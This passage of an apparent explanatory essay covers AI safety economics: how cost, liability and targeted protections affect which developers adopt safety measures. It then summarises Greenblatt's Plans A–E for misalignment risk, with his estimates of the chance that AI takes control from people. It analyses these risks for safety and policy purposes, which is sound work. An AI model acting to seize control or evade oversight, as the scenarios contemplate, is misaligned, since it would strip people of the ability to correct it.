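In the example of the five developers, research into cheaper techniques helps most at the start. The second developer joins when the total cost falls to 15 per cent, and the third when it falls to 9. Removing the last percentage point of contingent cost does not lead any more developers to join. After that, more research helps only if it finds a different protection against the same danger with a lower inherent cost.

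Another option is to raise the amount the two hold-outs will give up for safety, by 3 and 6 points respectively. Customers, recruits or investors who prefer careful companies might provide part of this increase, and common rules could provide the rest if governments managed to enforce them. Tan also proposes sharing the winner's prize, so that coming second is less disastrous, and making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm to both players. Tan argues that liability would deter developers beforehand even if nobody could collect the money after an extinction. But, like the liability Gans favours, it deters less once the damages would bankrupt the company.

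Developers can also reserve costly measures for the gravest risks. Suppose the 8 per cent cost is spread evenly over everything the systems do, and a new rule applies the protection to just a tenth of their uses. The cost falls to 0.8 per cent, and all five developers follow the rule. If that tenth contains 90 per cent of the danger, each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe drops from 10 to 1 per cent. The overall risk is then about 5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent when three developers adopt the full protection and two adopt none. If that tenth contains only half of the danger, the overall risk is about 23 per cent, so the broad rule is better even though fewer developers follow it. The narrow rule is a good choice where people can tell in advance which uses are dangerous, as they often can with biological weapons, but a worse one for a system that might misbehave in any of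 its uses.

The remaining option is for a leading developer to trade its lead for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all teams know one another's skill, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. A lead of 0.3 therefore allows a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half, so better relations allow more safety for the same lead.

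Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks possible futures by how much political will there is for safety:

- Plan A: strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work.
- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years.
- Plan C: the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment.
- Plan D: a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.
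- Plan E: almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt estimates the risk that AI takes control from people at 7 per cent under Plan A, about 45 per cent under Plan D and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but they differ widely, mostly because the plans differ in how much people are willing to give up for safety and how much time that provides.

Even so, Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the world ends up with Plan D. Cutting the risk under that plan from 45 to 44 per cent would lower the overall risk by half a percentage point. Making Plan A one percentage point more likely, and Plan D one point less likely, would lower it by 0.38 of a point. The choice depends on which change is easier to make, and a few dozen people inside a company may well find it easier to improve their employer's safety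 work than to arrange a treaty.

One drawback of Plan C is that a company has to race to gain a lead, and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also thinks a leader has more power to pull other companies towards good practices, though he says a company that is behind can do this to some extent too. Mowshowitz takes that last point as a reason not to race for first place, since he considers even the best current practices badly inadequate. A lead of a few months also doesn't last, and a company that uses it up on this year's models may have none left for more dangerous ones later.
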